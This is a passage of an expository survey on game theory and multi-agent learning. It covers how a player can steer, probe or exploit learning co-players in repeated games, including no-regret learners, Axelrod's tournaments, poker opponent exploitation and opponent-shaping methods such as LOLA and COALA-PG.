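The same reasoning limits steering in the coordination game. If a B-type's payoff is at least c higher from B than from A whatever she does, and his regret is at most √n, he can play A in at most √n/c rounds. A no-regret learner who loses by playing A every round therefore can't make the lasting switch to A that gave steering its value of 0.8n. He could make it if he also wanted to match her choice and only preferred matching on B.

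### Doing better than the value of commitment

Deng and colleagues also prove that the prober can't beat her Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round if any of these holds:

- The two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant.
- The co-player has only two actions.
- The co-player has *no swap regret*, which means that for each action he used, he could not have gained much by replacing it with another on just those rounds.

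The second case follows from the third. With two actions, he can replace the first with the second, replace the second with the first, or do both. The gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains, so a player with no regret also has no swap regret. Therefore, the most she can average in the long run in the game with T and B is 3.67.

When one player's gain is the other's loss, the prober's total can exceed what she could guarantee against any opponent by at most the learner's regret, according to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026). The paper gives strategies that reach this limit, up to a constant factor, against one common family of algorithms. The excess can keep growing, but its average per round goes to zero.

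With three actions and payoffs that don't cancel out, she can do much better. The game below comes from Deng and colleagues, with their small positive number set to 0.1. Her payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Her Stackelberg value is 0. She would like him to play Right while she plays Bottom, but if she plays Bottom more than half the time, he prefers Mid.

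Suppose he always picks the action that would have earned him the most so far, and she plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, Left's total rises to 50, Right's stays at 0 and Mid's falls to −500, so he plays Left and she gets 0. When she switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round and drops below Right after about 50 rounds. Mid gains 1 per round, but only gets back to 0 at the end. So he plays Right for about 450 rounds, and she gets 2 each time. Her total is about 900, an average of 0.9 per round.

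His total is about 0, and no single action played in every round would have given him more, so he has no regret. But Mid would have given him 1 in each of the 450 rounds when he played Right, so his swap regret is 450. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that a learner with no swap regret escapes this manipulation because it tracks payoffs separately for each action it took.

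The 500 rounds of Top are a probe that benefits her only by steering him. She already knows his payoffs and his rule, so she learns nothing from his reaction. She gains because his long memory keeps him away from Mid after circumstances have changed.

Deng and colleagues prove that this plan works against every *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. Multiplicative weights and other popular algorithms are mean-based. But Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, show that in some games a prober cannot beat the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner, but can against a learner using some other no-regret algorithm.

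Even where a better plan exists, the prober may not be able to find it. Deng and colleagues describe the learner's running totals as a position that she moves with each action, so choosing a plan means choosing a path. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) raised the question of whether an efficient algorithm can find the best plan against mean-based learners. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis answer no, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. For a broad class of mean-based learners, any efficient method falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round in some games, even though the prober knows the learner's payoffs and update rule.

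Adding more learners can weaken or strengthen the prober's position. In *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), a prober who faces two no-regret learners gets less than her Stackelberg value, because the learners need not settle into the equilibrium that the definition of that value assumes. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, call learners *non-manipulable* if the prober gains nothing by changing her behaviour over time instead of playing one fixed mixed strategy. A single no-regret learner is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret, but several learners that each have no swap regret can still be manipulable together, because they randomise independently.

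### Steering with payments

A prober who can pay her co-players can change their behavior more directly. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt or gather. Each gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. Two learners who start out gathering may never switch to hunting, because hunting alone earns nothing.

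Suppose a mediator promises 2.5 to any player who hunts while the other gathers. Hunting is then better whatever the other player does, since it yields 5 instead of 4 if the other hunts and 2.5 instead of 2 if the other gathers. If both hunt, the mediator owes nothing.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general method for no-regret learners. The mediator adds a small reward for the target action and compensates players for the others' deviations. No fixed total budget is enough however long the game runs, but the average payment per round can shrink to zero. When all players move once per round, at the same time, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of rounds.

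How quickly steering works depends on what the mediator can see. In games with several stages, it may observe only the moves players made, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. The error then shrinks more slowly, at a rate of n^(−1/8). Leaving constants aside, the error after 10,000 rounds is 0.32 instead of 0.1. Better observation is valuable here because it makes steering faster and cheaper.

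### Learning in order to steer

Most of these results assume that the prober knows the co-player's payoffs. If she doesn't, information can be valuable to her even when it would be useless without the power to steer.

Suppose, in the game with T and B, playing R against B gives the co-player a payoff of either 2, as before, or only 0.5, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If it is 0.5, he moves to R only when she plays T less than one third of the time. If he always plays L, she gets 2 by playing T in either case, so knowing his payoffs is worth nothing. If she can steer him and knows his payoffs, she gets 3.67 when the payoff is 2 and 3.33 when it is 0.5, ignoring small margins, for an average of 3.5. If she can steer him but doesn't know his payoffs, playing T two thirds of the time gives her 3.67 when the payoff is 2 but only 1.67 when it is 0.5, so she does better playing T one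 third of the time and getting 3.33 in both cases.

Information is then worth 0.17 per round, but only because she can steer. Steering accounts for most of the total gain of 1.5, whichever we count first. It accounts for all of the gain if we count learning first, and for 1.33 if we count steering first, which leaves 0.17 for learning.

She may be unable to get this information from play. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games that differ only in the co-player's payoffs. For any method she uses, there is a no-regret learner against which she reaches the Stackelberg value in one game but falls short of it by a fixed amount per round in the other. She could steer him in both if she knew which game she was in, so they conclude that the obstacle is learning rather than steering.

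She needs to know only the points at which he switches from one action to another, though, not his exact payoffs. Doubling all his payoffs, or adding a bonus that depends only on her move, doesn't change those points. Once she has located them closely enough, she can play a mixture slightly on the safe side.

She can locate them if she knows something about how he learns. Some learners always shift towards whichever action was better against her last mixture. If he learns this way and has two actions, and she has two moves, she can test a mixture, see which way he shifts, discard the half of the range this rules out, and repeat. In the example above, she could learn which payoffs he has by playing T half the time for one round, if she can see his mixture.

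Another method applies to *mirror ascent*, a family of algorithms that adjust a player's mixture step by step toward higher payoff. If she knows the step size and the form of the update, she can play each of her moves in turn, measure how his mixture shifts, and work out his payoffs. She has to repeat each test because his updates contain random noise. Suppose his regret grows like √n. In Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar's bound, her loss from the tests then grows like n^(2/3), while her loss from the safety margin and his remaining mistakes grows like n^(3/4). In a long game, the loss from finding out his payoffs is therefore the smaller of the two. They also prove that she can't do much better than n^(3/4).

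How long the tests take depends on the co-player's memory. To see how he responds to a new mixture, the prober has to play it until it outweighs whatever else he remembers. Brown and colleagues prove that she can find her Stackelberg strategy in a reasonable number of rounds against learners that adapt quickly to recent play, as long as she could find it with a reasonable number of direct questions about his best responses. Against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds she needs grows exponentially with the number of her actions. If the first test takes 100 rounds and each later test has to last as long as all the play before it, ten tests take 51,200 rounds, instead of the 1,000 they would take at 100 rounds each. In the games that Brown and colleagues use to prove this, she can find the strategy much faster against learners with no swap regret. So the long memory that the prober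 profited from in the three-action game can also make a co-player's payoffs slower to learn.

Payments can make learning easier. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that a mediator who can pay no-regret learners and send them signals can learn their payoffs to any desired precision, in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game. The mediator can then steer them to a chosen equilibrium without knowing their payoffs in advance. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the prober in that result could influence the co-player only through her own moves.

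In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the mediator has less information because it sees only the final outcome of each round. Learning the payoffs to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The method alternates between learning, computing a target and steering. The mediator's shortfall from its best outcome shrinks like n^(−1/4) and its average payment like n^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors.

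Sometimes the mediator has to steer before it can learn. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) considers very large populations in an environment whose workings the mediator doesn't know. The mediator first pays the agents to explore, learns about the environment from what happens to them, and then uses that information to steer them better.

A mediator may also know the payoffs but not how the agents learn. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards offered. The mediator has a finite list of candidate learning rules, one of which is correct, and can simulate them all. But it gets only one run with the real agents, so it can't undo the changes that a test payment makes to their policies.

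Huang and colleagues look for the strategy with the best average score over the candidate rules. The strategy can depend on everything the mediator has seen so far. The score rewards a good final outcome and subtracts the payments. It contains no reward for information, so the mediator explores only when exploring helps it steer. With enough weight on the outcome, the chosen strategy ends close to the target under every candidate rule, as long as some strategy can do so. When there are few candidate rules, the mediator tracks how likely each one is. When there are many, Huang and colleagues use an approximation that explores first and steers afterwards.

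The co-player may be equally unsure about the prober. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024), the co-player chooses his learning algorithm in advance. He knows that the prober will exploit it as well as she can, but he knows only the probabilities of her possible payoffs. The paper gives an efficient way to compute the no-regret algorithm that leaves him best off. In some games, another algorithm does at least as well as standard ones such as multiplicative weights against every possible prober, and better against some.

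## When does a probe pay mainly for what it reveals?

Probing a frozen co-player can benefit the prober only through what it reveals. But a co-player with a fixed policy is not always frozen. Someone who answers any insult with a lifelong feud may never revise that rule, but an insult still changes how he behaves. Before testing someone who might follow such a rule, the prober has to consider what each possible type of co-player would do after the test.

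### An unforgiving co-player

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the prober plays ten rounds against a co-player who is equally likely to have either of two fixed policies: always cooperate, or cooperate until the prober defects and then defect for the rest of the game.

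Her safe plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when he can no longer retaliate. This earns her 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against either type. If she were told his type before the first round, she would defect in every round against the type that always cooperates, earning 50, and keep to the safe plan against the unforgiving type. Her expected total would then be 41, so being told his type is worth 41 − 32 = 9.

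She can also find out for herself by defecting in the first round. If he always cooperates, she keeps defecting and gets 50. If he is unforgiving, she gets 5 once and then 1 in each of the other nine rounds, a total of 14. Her average is 32, the same as for safe play. Testing the unforgiving type leaves her 18 worse off than safe play. This is an average loss of 9 across the two types, which cancels the 9 that the information is worth.

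| Probability that he always cooperates | Safe play | Defect at once | Told his type | Value of being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 23 | 36.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 32 | 41 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 41 | 45.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 1.8 |

Waiting doesn't help her. At even odds, each round after the first defection gives her 5 or 1, an average of 3, the same as she gets from mutual cooperation. Her expected total is therefore 32 whichever round she first defects in. The break-even probability is one half for a game of any length.

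When he is more likely than not to be the type who always cooperates, she benefits from defecting at once, but not because of what it reveals. Once she has defected, she does best to keep defecting whatever he does, since she gets 5 instead of 3 from the type who always cooperates and 1 instead of 0 from the other. His reaction reveals his type, but she would do just as well without seeing it.

His reaction becomes useful if she can restore cooperation after defecting. She can do this if the unforgiving type is replaced by one who starts by cooperating and then copies her previous move. She defects in round one and cooperates in round two. If he defects in round two, she cooperates until the last round, then defects, and gets 5 + 0 + 7 × 3 + 5 = 31, which is 1 less than safe play. If he cooperates, she defects from round three on and gets 5 + 3 + 8 × 5 = 48. Her average is 39.5, which is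 7.5 more than safe play and 1.5 less than if someone had told her his type. Without seeing his moves, she could average at most 34, by alternating between defection and cooperation and then defecting in both of the last two rounds. So 5.5 of the 7.5 comes from seeing how he reacts.

### Wiping his memory or hiding the probe

The prober can also use what she learns from the unforgiving co-player if he forgets each ten-round game before the next one begins. She defects throughout the first game and scores 32 on average, the same as if she had played safe. She then knows his type, which raises her average score in each later game from 32 to 41. Over ten games she gains an average of 81 compared with always playing safe. If he remembered, the ten games would amount to one game of 100 rounds, and the test would do no better on average than playing safe.

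The value of the information now grows with the number of games. In the coordination game, the co-player's ordinary moves soon revealed his type. Here, both types cooperate as long as she does, so she could play safely for years without learning which one she faces.

Wiping a co-player's memory undoes a probe only if the probe changed nothing else. A co-player who has forgotten a quarrel may still be short of the money he lost in it. Computer programs don't always start afresh either. Knight, Campbell and colleagues recreated a computer tournament in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) and found that one program failed to reset its count of its opponent's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one match to the next, depending on the compiler.

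Another way to limit steering is to hide the probe. Suppose a firm wants to know how far a supplier will lower his price, and has an employee pose as a private customer and haggle with him. The supplier's willingness to bargain affects how he treats both the stranger and, later, the firm, so the test is informative. He doesn't connect the stranger with the firm, so he has no reason to treat the firm differently afterwards. But if the haggling convinces him that demand is weak, he may lower his price for everyone, in which case the probe has steered him even though he doesn't know who was behind it.

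If he doesn't notice the probe, his behavior isn't a reaction to it. The probe then amounts to a secret look, and as in Chicken, it can't hurt her unless he suspects it.

### Exploring under a prior over types

A prober who doesn't know the co-player's type can start from a *prior*, a probability for each type, and update it by Bayes' rule. After she takes action a and he responds with r, the probability of type t becomes

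P(t | r, a) = P(r | t, a) · P(t) / Σ P(r | t′, a) · P(t′),

where the sum runs over all types t′. The action appears in the formula because it determines how much she can learn. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both types respond to cooperation by cooperating, so her probabilities stay where they were. Only defection makes them respond differently.

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch built programs that explore in this way. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), their program learned a model of its rival in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and exploration improved its results significantly. But a program that relies on a single model can underestimate the danger of a test. If the model predicts that the rival will always cooperate, the program will treat defecting as safe. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998), they replaced the single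 model with a probability distribution over several. The program judges each action by its long-run contribution to both its payoff and its knowledge of the rival. Their algorithm efficiently finds an almost optimal plan for a given distribution, and they reported that it did better than other ways of exploring in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, cites the 1999 journal article *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* among methods that look ahead to estimate the value of information. The survey warns that exploratory actions may change the other agent in unintended ways, and says researchers have given this risk relatively little attention. The lookahead methods are also hard to use in complex settings because the computation they need grows exponentially. Unlike the designer of an ordinary experiment,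 the prober usually doesn't know in advance how much a test will harm her in the long run.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, include uncertainty about the game itself as well as about the other players. Leaving out the uncertainty about the game, their rule for a repeated game is

Q(a, b) = Σ P(c | b) · [u(a, c) + γ V(b′)], with V(b) = max_a Q(a, b).

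Here b is the prober's beliefs and whatever she needs to remember of past play, c is the co-player's move, and b′ is b updated after she sees c. The discount factor γ, which is below one, reduces the weight of later payoffs. The rule contains no separate reward for exploring. A test is worthwhile if better beliefs raise V(b′) enough to make up for what she loses by testing. Because b includes past play, V(b′) also reflects any retaliation the test provokes.

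Exact solutions are usually too hard to compute, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tried two approximations. One looks a single step ahead. The other adapts a single-agent method from *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999), and adds to each action's estimated value the average gain from learning its true value. That gain is zero unless the knowledge would change the choice. If the best action seems worth 3 and another seems worth 2, learning that the second is really worth 2.5 gains nothing, while learning that it is worth 5 gains 2. The method overstates the information gained from trying an action, because a single try seldom reveals the action's exact value.

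They tested both approximations in a game where two players with the same payoffs each have three moves. On average, both get 10 if they both play their first move or both play their third, and 2 if they both play their second. If one plays the first and the other the third, both lose 20. All other combinations give them 0. Three earlier methods, designed to steer play towards the best equilibria, reached one in almost all of 30 runs, but incurred so many penalties along the way that the Bayesian players earned significantly more in total. With a discount factor of 0.95, the one-step method reached a best equilibrium in 14 runs and the equilibrium worth 2 in the other 16, while the other Bayesian method reached a best equilibrium in 25. With a discount factor of 0.75, however, a general-purpose learning algorithm outperformed the second Bayesian method.

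When the penalty rose to 100, Bayesian players who started with good information about the payoffs did best, even though they settled for a payoff of 2 in 22 or 23 of the 30 runs, depending on the method. They would have lost more searching for the best equilibrium than they would have gained by finding it.

These results are weaker evidence about probing another agent than the theory might suggest. Both players in each run were the same kind of learner, but each Bayesian player predicted the other's next move from the frequency of past moves, as though the other's policy were fixed. The calculation therefore ignored any effect a player's moves had on the other's learning. The value-of-information method also sampled different possible games while averaging over the partner's strategies, so it measured what a player could learn about the payoffs, not about the partner. Since the players shared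 all their payoffs, neither had any reason to punish the other for probing.

A bad prior can make even a program that learns from every move perform poorly. In the first computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized around 1980, a program called DOWNING estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected. According to the software library Axelrod-Python, it initially set both probabilities to 0.5, which made defecting (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3) look better than cooperating (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). DOWNING came tenth. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) calculated that it would have won by a large margin if it had started by assuming that its opponents would respond to what it did.

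### TESTER in Axelrod's second tournament

Axelrod gave everyone who entered the second tournament a full report of the first. The report said that the winner was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, and that an even more forgiving program would have done better. Many people submitted forgiving programs, and others submitted programs designed to exploit them, such as David Gladstein's TESTER.

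TESTER defects on the first move. If its opponent ever defects, it cooperates and then plays TIT FOR TAT for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it cooperates on the second and third moves and then defects on every other move. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second* also includes a version based on the surviving program. That version defects as often as it can while keeping its defections, not counting the first, below half of its moves.

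Testing TIT FOR TAT loses TESTER only one point. TESTER gets 5 and then 0 in the first two rounds, instead of 3 and 3 from mutual cooperation, and the two programs cooperate after that. TESTER does much better against TIT FOR TWO TATS, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. TESTER never defects twice in a row, so it can keep exploiting this opponent. In a match of 151 moves, the average length in the tournament, it gets 603 points, compared with 453 from steady cooperation. Against an unforgiving opponent, TESTER gets only 153, and this loss of 300 points cancels its gains from two opponents it can exploit.

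TESTER came 46th out of 63. It exploited several programs that would have done well in the first tournament, including three variants of DOWNING. The variants calculated that TESTER cooperated just over half the time after they had cooperated, so they kept cooperating. They would have done better to defect on the second move, because TESTER would then have responded by cooperating.

TRANQUILIZER, by Craig Feathers, tested its opponents later. It usually cooperated for the first dozen or two dozen moves, then defected once, and defected more often if its opponent did not retaliate. It came 27th. Axelrod attributes both programs' results to the punishment they provoked, which made many of their matches less rewarding than mutual cooperation. Each did better than TIT FOR TAT against fewer than a third of the programs. Of the 62 entries, 39 never defected first, but anyone hoping to exploit such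 programs also needs to know how many of them retaliate.

Knight and colleagues reran the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code, and TESTER came 36th overall. Only one other program's rank changed by as many as ten places. TIT FOR TAT won about 63% of the reruns, so a different set of random numbers could have given Axelrod another winner. They also checked his finding that a program's scores against five opponents, including TESTER, were enough to predict its overall score. In the reruns, those five scores accounted for about 96% of the variation in overall scores. So TESTER's probes helped Axelrod tell strong programs from weak ones, though they did little to help TESTER itself.

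### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Each player has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees at least a certain expected payoff, the *value* of the game, against any opponent. In the matching game, where the prober wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, the value is 0, and she can guarantee it by tossing her coin, without knowing anything about the co-player. Libratus and other strong poker programs do the same on a much larger scale by playing close to an equilibrium.

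But the coin toss gives her 0 even against someone who shows heads 70% of the time. If she knew about his habit, she could always show heads and expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round. So observing a weak opponent is worth something, provided she is willing to leave the equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, makes the same criticism of equilibrium play, but reports that methods for modelling opponents have had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

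In poker, players sometimes pay for such observations. Suppose the pot holds 10 and a player's opponent bets another 10. If she pays 10 to call, she sees his cards, and wins 20 if he was bluffing. She thinks that either 10% or 50% of his bets are bluffs, with equal probability, so the chance of a bluff is 30%. Calling is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1. But if she catches him bluffing, the probability that he is the frequent bluffer rises from 50% to 83%, and calling in the next such hand is worth 3. If he wasn't bluffing, she folds next time and loses nothing more. The information is worth at least 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 in each later hand like this, so the call pays for itself if there are two or more. This assumes he keeps bluffing at the same rate. If getting caught makes him bluff less, she loses some of the benefit.

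Exploiting a habit is risky because the prober may have misjudged it, and if she always shows heads, she is easy to beat. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) studies how to limit this risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines the goal as exploiting an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation.

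One way to exploit an opponent safely is to stake only what he has given away. Suppose the co-player in the matching game can also drop his coin, which loses him 1 whatever she does. Whenever he drops it, she is 1 ahead of what the game guarantees her, and she can risk that 1 on a guess about his next choice. If she guesses wrong, she still has the guaranteed amount. She can't safely stake her lucky wins, because an opponent who anticipated her guesses could push her expected total below zero. In the ordinary matching game, all his choices have the same expected payoff when she chooses by coin toss, so he never gives anything away and she can't exploit him safely.

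According to Jeary and Turrini, safe exploitation has worked in small games, where players typically know the equilibrium in advance. In no-limit Texas hold 'em, the equilibrium is too hard to compute exactly, so programs find an approximate one in a simplified version of the game. Ge et al. (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, set a different standard, under which trying to exploit an opponent should not make a program more exploitable than it would otherwise have been. Their method adjusts the strategy during play, and in tests on popular poker games it won more from weak opponents than earlier methods did, while giving away less.

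A prober can't gain by luring an opponent into worse play if he keeps to an equilibrium strategy, because that limits his expected loss whatever she does. Against a no-regret learner, her average gain from luring shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Luring can work against other opponents. Suppose an opponent shows heads half the time, but after winning the first round he grows careless and shows heads 90% of the time for the next ten. A prober who deliberately loses the first round gives up 1 and then expects to win 10 × 0.8 = 8. The net gain of 7 comes entirely from steering him, because without the lure she would have had nothing exploitable to learn.

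With some opponents, luring and prediction are hard to tell apart. Blum and Dutz (2025), in *Understanding Bias-Driven Opponent Models in Competitive Gameplay*, describe several kinds of biased opponent that a player can beat in nearly every round. One always chooses whatever would have been best against the other player's last move. In the matching game, he shows tails after she has shown heads, and heads after tails. If she alternates, she wins every round after the first. Each of her moves fully determines his next one, but all of her profit comes from being able to predict him, since she doesn't care which side he shows as long as she knows it beforehand.

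## What have experiments with learning co-players shown?

So far, the plans for luring a co-player have come from someone who already knew how the co-player learns. *Opponent shaping* trains an agent to find such plans itself by taking into account, and exploiting, its effect on how co-players learn. Most experiments compare a shaping agent with an ordinary one. This shows whether the shaping agent does better, but it may have gained by predicting the co-player more accurately rather than by steering it. To separate the two, an experimenter can use a co-player that doesn't learn, hide the co-player's reactions from the prober, or add a baseline agent that models the co-player without trying to change it.

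### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first widely used method. A learning agent's policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A *naive learner* repeatedly updates its parameters in whatever direction raises its own expected payoff, treating its co-player's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the payoff it will have after the co-player's next naive update.

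Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the prober and the co-player, V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs, and δ and η the sizes of their learning steps. With one parameter each, the prober's update is

Δθ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the naive update. The second term multiplies how much the co-player's parameter matters to the prober by how much the prober's parameter changes the direction in which the co-player learns.

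In the game with T and B, let x be the probability that she plays T and y the probability that he plays L. Her expected payoff is 3 + x − 2y, and his is xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y). Without the common factor δ, the first term of her LOLA update is 1, because T always gives her 1 more than B. The second term is −6η, because her payoff falls by 2 for each unit rise in y, and his gradient towards L rises by 3 for each unit rise in x. If she learns naively, she moves to T, he follows to L, and she gets 2. If she uses LOLA with η above one sixth, she moves to B, he learns to play R, and she gets 3.

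Her best commitment, playing T two thirds of the time, would give her 3.67. LOLA does not reach it because the update has the same sign at every x, so she moves all the way to B. If η is below one sixth, the steering term is too weak and she ends up at T, like a naive learner.

A fuller calculation of her payoff after his next step adds a third term to the update, δη · (∂V₂/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂). This term adjusts her policy to where his is heading without steering him, so it is a response to information. Foerster and colleagues dropped it to concentrate on steering. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) keeps it and reports that having both terms is key to stable shaping. An earlier method by Zhang and Lesser predicts the co-player's next update and responds to it but, unlike LOLA, takes that update as given. In the game with T and B, such a prediction would be worth nothing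 to the prober.

Foerster and colleagues ran pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA agents 50 times each in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The naive learners mostly ended up defecting, while the LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat. In the version with exact calculations, both kinds of agent had the same information about the payoffs, and their learning rules differed only in LOLA's steering term. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of steering, but only when both players steer, so it doesn't show what one player would gain by steering alone. In other tests, a LOLA agent earned more than a naive co-player, and LOLA had the highest average return in a tournament against several other learning algorithms.

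### When both players try to shape

LOLA assumes its co-player is naive, so when two LOLA agents play each other, each is wrong about the other. Suppose the prober and her neighbour sell the same crop at a price of 3 minus their total output, and growing it costs nothing. Two naive learners settle at an output of 1 each and earn 1 each. The results below use η = 0.5.

| Who uses LOLA | Prober's output | Co-player's output | Prober earns | Co-player earns |
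|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prober only | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.56 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Against a naive neighbour, the prober grows more, the neighbour cuts back, and she earns more at his expense. If both use LOLA, each grows more, expecting the other to cut back. Neither cuts back enough, and both end up worse off than two naive learners would. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because a LOLA agent expects to shape its co-player without having to adapt to being shaped. It also notes that LOLA can push agents away from a point where ordinary learning would have stayed, as happens here at an output of 1 each.

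In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual shaping helps both players only under some settings. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, varied the number of naive learning steps that each LOLA agent looks ahead. With few steps, pairs learned to cooperate. With many, their payoffs were low because each agent was trying to *extort* the other rather than simply defecting. An extorting agent makes cooperation the other player's best option while keeping the larger share for itself. A policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead did this to a new naive learner that trained against it.

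The proposed explanation is that LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. After a few simulated steps, that learner still resembles the real co-player, which is hard to extort. After many steps, the simulated learner has become easy to extort, so the LOLA agent trains against an opponent unlike the one it actually faces.

### Treating the whole course of learning as one game

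LOLA can't plan a sacrifice that pays off many updates later, such as the 500 rounds of Top in the three-action game. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu and colleagues removed this limit by treating the co-player's entire course of learning as one long game. Each move in the long game consists of choosing a policy for an ordinary game. The co-player then updates his policy, and the prober chooses again. Her aim is to maximize

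J(φ₁, ψ₁) + J(φ₂, ψ₂) + … + J(φ_M, ψ_M),

where J is her expected payoff in one ordinary game, and φ_m and ψ_m are the two players' policies in game m. She doesn't need to know the co-player's learning rule, because she can discover by trial and error how his policies respond. If his learning rule is fixed, the problem becomes one of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a single agent learns from rewards.

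Meulemans and colleagues adapted this approach to agents that carry a long record of past games in memory. They found that training can easily give the prober too little credit for steering. Suppose a co-player updates his policy after playing 100 games in parallel. One action by the prober in one game changes that update by only about 1%, but the co-player then uses the updated policy in all 100 of the next games. A training rule that counts only the payoffs that follow in the same game misses 99% of the later effect. Their own rule, COALA-PG, counts the later payoffs in every parallel game.

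In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG learned to extort naive learners. Early in each series of games, they got the naive learners to defect less, and towards the end they exploited them. Extortion can still leave the victim better off than mutual defection would. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. If one player defects in a quarter of the rounds and the other always cooperates, the defector averages 1.25 and the cooperator averages 0.5.

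Agents trained with the 2022 rule defected from the start, and so did agents trained with a version of COALA-PG that ignored the parallel games. Both had the same kind of network and the same long record of the co-player's behaviour as the successful agents, so having that information was not enough. They lacked a training signal that gave proper weight to steering the co-player. The 2022 rule had produced cooperation in Lu and colleagues' experiments, which used much simpler policies and exact payoffs. Because the naive co-players never stop learning, this comparison doesn't show how useful the same record would be against one that had stopped.

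Two agents that had both learned to extort became cooperative when they trained against each other. But a group of only learning-aware agents, trained from scratch, never got out of mutual defection. Adding naive learners to the group led to cooperation, even though each agent had to work out from play which kind it was facing. The naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to try steering their co-players, and meeting others that also steered then made extortion unprofitable.

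Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Each would rather the other did the cleaning, and each can "zap" the other, which freezes the victim for a while. COALA-PG agents exploited naive co-players by getting them to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The naive co-players still earned more than they did against agents trained by the other methods, because the total was larger, even though the COALA-PG agents took an unfair share of it.

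### Steering a co-player that adapts within a game

A co-player can also adapt without changing any parameters, if its fixed policy responds to what has happened so far. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained such agents on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs that never learned. Each program had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing.

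The agents learned to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues then traced how this came about in three stages:

1. An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to identify each program during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent's parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its habit of adapting.
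3. They let two such extorters train against each other, and both became more cooperative.

The first stage comes close to the case where a probe is useful only for what it reveals. The programs' rules never change, but some programs respond to the last move, so an agent can still influence what they do next. In the second stage, another agent exploits the same adaptability. The exploited agent's later moves still depend on what the other agent does, so it is not a frozen co-player even though its parameters are fixed.

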